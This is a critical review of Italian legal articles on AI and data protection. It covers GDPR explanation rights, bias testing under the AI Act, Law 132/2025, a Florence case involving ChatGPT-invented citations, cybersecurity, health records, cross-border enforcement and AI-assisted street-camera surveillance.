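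Balduzzi sets out four readings of how much explanation the GDPR guarantees and leaves the question open. The EU's Court of Justice had largely answered it in February 2025, when it held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a credit check, that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The judgment is the article's most serious omission, although it supports her view that courts are extending the protection. She also accepts too readily that accurate systems must be opaque. For example, a town that ranks applicants for public housing by income and family size can use a points formula that anyone can check.

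Her best argument concerns bias. To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a developer may need data on ethnicity. But the principle of data minimisation limits organisations to the personal data they need, and the GDPR generally bans the use of sensitive data. Some scholars argue that Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires organisations to build data protection into their systems from the start, permits such tests. Balduzzi replies that this would leave organisations to work out their own duties. She sees more promise in Article 10 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias and explicitly lets them use sensitive data when synthetic or anonymised data is not enough.

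But she describes this permission as covering only providers, so a public body may not be able to test a system it has bought. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have extended the permission to deployers, and officials should check whether the amended Act does.

Balduzzi wants lawyers to look for solutions in the existing text first and to ask for targeted amendments only where gaps remain. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data and Article 22, but she does not discuss the proposal.

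### Who answers for a public body's decision

Italy's administrative courts dealt with this question before the AI Act existed. Balduzzi describes judgments of 2019 in which the Council of State, the highest of these courts, considered an algorithm that assigned teachers to schools. The algorithm was not AI, but the court's three principles apply to AI as well:

- People must know that an algorithm is in use and receive an understandable account of its rules.
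- A human must be able to check, confirm or overturn the result.
- The public body must prevent discriminatory results, if necessary by correcting the data.

The Council of State ruled out fully automated procedures but did not say how much a human must contribute. The lower courts had gone further and allowed computers only an auxiliary role.

Law 132/2025 is closer to the lower courts' position. Under Article 14, public bodies can use AI only to support their decisions, and the person who decides remains solely responsible. Public bodies must also tell people how the system works, keep its use traceable and train their staff. So if an AI system recommends refusing a grant, an official who refuses it needs reasons that would justify the decision without the recommendation. Balduzzi explains the courts' principles but does not discuss this law, which now applies.

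Other articles in the official text, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, add to these duties. Any use of AI must be compatible with the purposes for which an organisation collected the data, and explanations must be in plain language. In health care, the doctor always decides, and patients have a right to know that AI is being used. Public purchasing platforms may favour suppliers that process strategic data in Italy.

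Naming a responsible person does not ensure a real review. An official with hundreds of files to clear may simply approve what the system suggests, a habit known as automation bias. Article 14 requires training but does not specify how much time or evidence a proper review needs.

AgID has tried to turn such principles into procedures. In February 2025 it opened a consultation on draft guidelines for public bodies that adopt AI, covering topics including risk assessment, data quality and staff skills. The guidelines can help a body organise its work, but the statute determines who is responsible for a decision. The December articles do not explain the guidelines, so officials need to get the current version from AgID.

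### Invented judgments in court

Giovanna Pistorio begins with a trademark dispute in Florence in which one party's filing cited judgments that ChatGPT had invented. An assistant in the law office had done the research without the lawyer's knowledge. The other side asked for a penalty under Article 96 of the civil procedure code, which punishes litigation in bad faith. The court refused on 14 March 2025 because nobody had proved bad faith or damage, and the false citations merely added to a defence the party had already set out.

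Pistorio then attributes AI systems' mistakes to their opacity and to people's choices about design and data, but most of her examples concern discrimination. One US health system used past spending to predict which patients needed care, and it favoured white patients because less had been spent on Black patients in the same state of health. The example is sound, but it concerns a different fault from the one in Florence. A language model can invent a judgment even if its training data are accurate, because it generates plausible text without necessarily looking anything up.

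Pistorio proposes digital education, a stronger culture of equality and constant human supervision. Only supervision directly addresses the Florence problem, and she herself says that people trust machines too readily. A more useful rule would require lawyers and court staff to open every cited judgment in an official database before relying on it.

Some of her evidence is also weak. Citing an article on the magazine's own site, she argues that AI becomes less reliable as it becomes more powerful, because the rate of false answers in OpenAI's tests rose from about 15% to 33% and then 48%. But the 48% was for o4-mini, a smaller model than o3, which scored 33%, so the figures do not support her conclusion. She also says that a New York court punished a lawyer for carelessness in *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known American case of this kind, but the judge found bad faith. She describes Italy's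 AI law as a bill still before the Chamber of Deputies, although it had been in force since October.

### Cybersecurity and digital health

Colapietro argues that cybersecurity is a condition for exercising other rights, because people cannot use an online public service that an attack has shut down. ACN handled 756 cyber events affecting national public institutions in 2024, up from 383 in 2023. Events are a wider category than incidents with a confirmed impact, and he notes that new rules and better detection explain part of the rise. He criticises Law 90/2024 on national cybersecurity for providing no new money and neglecting public employees' skills. His own proposals mostly concern schools and would do little for officials already in their jobs.

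Beatrice Perego writes about telemedicine and the electronic health record, which collects a patient's documents from different health services. The Garante rejected a draft decree on the record in August 2022. In June 2024 it announced proceedings against 18 regions and the two autonomous provinces, because patients' rights and safeguards varied from place to place. Perego recommends common technical standards and better coordination between authorities. The Garante's findings support her point about unequal treatment, but she gives no figures to support her claim that the record reduces medical errors.

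Lorenzo Maria Lucarelli Tonini proposes a public platform for medical visits in the metaverse, a shared virtual environment that users enter through avatars. He cites in support a recommendation on AI in prisons, which he attributes to the Council of the European Union. The recommendation came from the Council of Europe, a separate organisation that does not make EU law, so it does not show that EU lawmakers are preparing for such a platform.

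### Which authority handles a complaint

Veronica Montozzi explains how national data protection authorities apply the GDPR together. When a company's use of data affects several countries, the authority in the country where it has its main establishment takes the lead. This is called the one-stop shop because the company deals with only one authority. The lead authority has three weeks to decide whether to handle a complaint that another authority has received. If it does, it drafts a decision and the other authorities have four weeks to object. The European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles any remaining dispute, normally within a month and by a two-thirds majority.

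Montozzi objects that the authorities still follow different national procedures, which slows their cooperation and makes disputes more likely. She supports a regulation that the Commission proposed in 2023, with a common complaint form and earlier exchanges between authorities. The Commission and the Board had reported the same problems, but she examines no cases and gives no figures on delays. A critic could answer that common procedures achieve little if the lead authority lacks staff. The article's footnotes are also missing, so many quotations have no source beside them. The EU had already adopted the regulation in November 2025, and it applies from April 2027.

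The Garante's action against ChatGPT would have been a useful example. In March 2023 the Garante temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It could act alone because OpenAI then had no establishment in the EU. OpenAI later opened one in Ireland, and the Irish regulator became the lead authority for infringements that continued after that.

Montozzi notes that the one-stop shop does not cover public bodies, so a complaint about an Italian town or ministry stays with the Garante.

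### Video surveillance and the Constitution

In his article for Agendadigitale.eu, Marco Ladu argues that privacy law alone cannot deal with cheap, powerful cameras. People who know they may be on camera behave differently, even if nobody stops them from going anywhere. He therefore treats surveillance as a matter of constitutional freedoms, including movement, assembly and expression.

Ladu accepts that cameras can be lawful. The Constitution also protects property, the home and the administration of justice, and footage can serve as evidence for either side in a trial. But each use must be proportionate to its purpose, and he thinks blanket monitoring of public space is unconstitutional. He proposes that public authorities use surveillance only if Parliament has authorised it by law, legislation limits its times, methods and purposes, and independent bodies check it regularly.

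He applies this test to the security decree of April 2025, which allows police officers to wear body cameras. He considers the provision too vague because it never requires the cameras and doesn't limit their use. He also objects that the government avoided parliamentary debate by issuing a decree. Yet the criminal lawyers he quotes say that Parliament had already spent about a hundred sittings on the same measures when they were in a bill. Parliament also converted the decree into law in June. A critic could add that Legislative Decree 51/2018 already limits how the police use personal data.

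Ladu mainly wants stricter enforcement for private cameras. Owners should put up signs and film only the area they need to protect, but he says many do not. He bases this on his own observation and cites no survey or inspection figures.

His conditions for public surveillance are also stricter than current law. Since 2021 the Italian privacy code has let public bodies base some uses of personal data on general administrative acts as well as on laws and regulations. His standard is reasonable for intrusive systems, but it would be slow and burdensome for a camera that only counts cars.

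### A town that adds AI to its street cameras

A town might want software that analyses its street-camera footage to count vehicles, detect fights or recognise faces. The legal risks differ greatly between these uses. Ladu discusses facial recognition and predictive analysis only briefly, but his argument raises several questions the town's officials would need to answer.

| Question that follows from Ladu's argument | What the officials must find elsewhere |
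|---|---|
| Does a law authorise the system and limit its purposes, times and methods? | Whether the rules on town cameras also cover AI analysis |
| Is the system necessary, or would better lighting or more patrols work? | How to carry out an impact assessment |
| Will it cover a few places or most of the town? | How long the town can keep the footage |
| Will it identify people, and has a judge authorised this? | The AI Act's limits on facial recognition and any separate Italian ban |
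| Will it try to predict crime? | The AI Act's ban on predicting individual offences from profiling alone |
| Might it discourage people from attending a protest? | How to test this risk and record the result |
| Who will check the system independently, and how often? | When the town must consult the Garante |

On the first question, Ladu cites a 2017 decree on urban safety that allows towns to install cameras. A 2009 decree already allowed this and normally limits storage to seven days. Neither decree clearly authorises every kind of AI analysis.

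The article's biggest practical gap is that Ladu never mentions the data protection impact assessment. This is a written analysis, done before the system starts, of the risks to people and the measures that would reduce them. The GDPR requires one for large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places. If a high risk remains, the town must consult the Garante before starting the system. Legislative Decree 51/2018 has similar rules for police work, so the officials also need to establish whether the system is for managing traffic or preventing crime.

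Ladu doesn't discuss the AI Act either. The Act has banned live facial recognition by police in public places since February 2025, with narrow exceptions. Some other biometric systems count as high-risk, and public bodies will have to assess their effects on fundamental rights once the postponed duties apply. In 2021 Italy also suspended facial recognition cameras in public places, except for some police and judicial work. That suspension was due to end in December 2025, so the town needs to check whether Parliament has extended or replaced it.

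The city of Trento took part in two EU-funded research projects that used AI to analyse material including street video and sound. In January 2024 the Garante fined the city €50,000 and ordered it to delete the data. The city had no adequate legal basis, had not anonymised the data properly and could not show that it had carried out an impact assessment beforehand.
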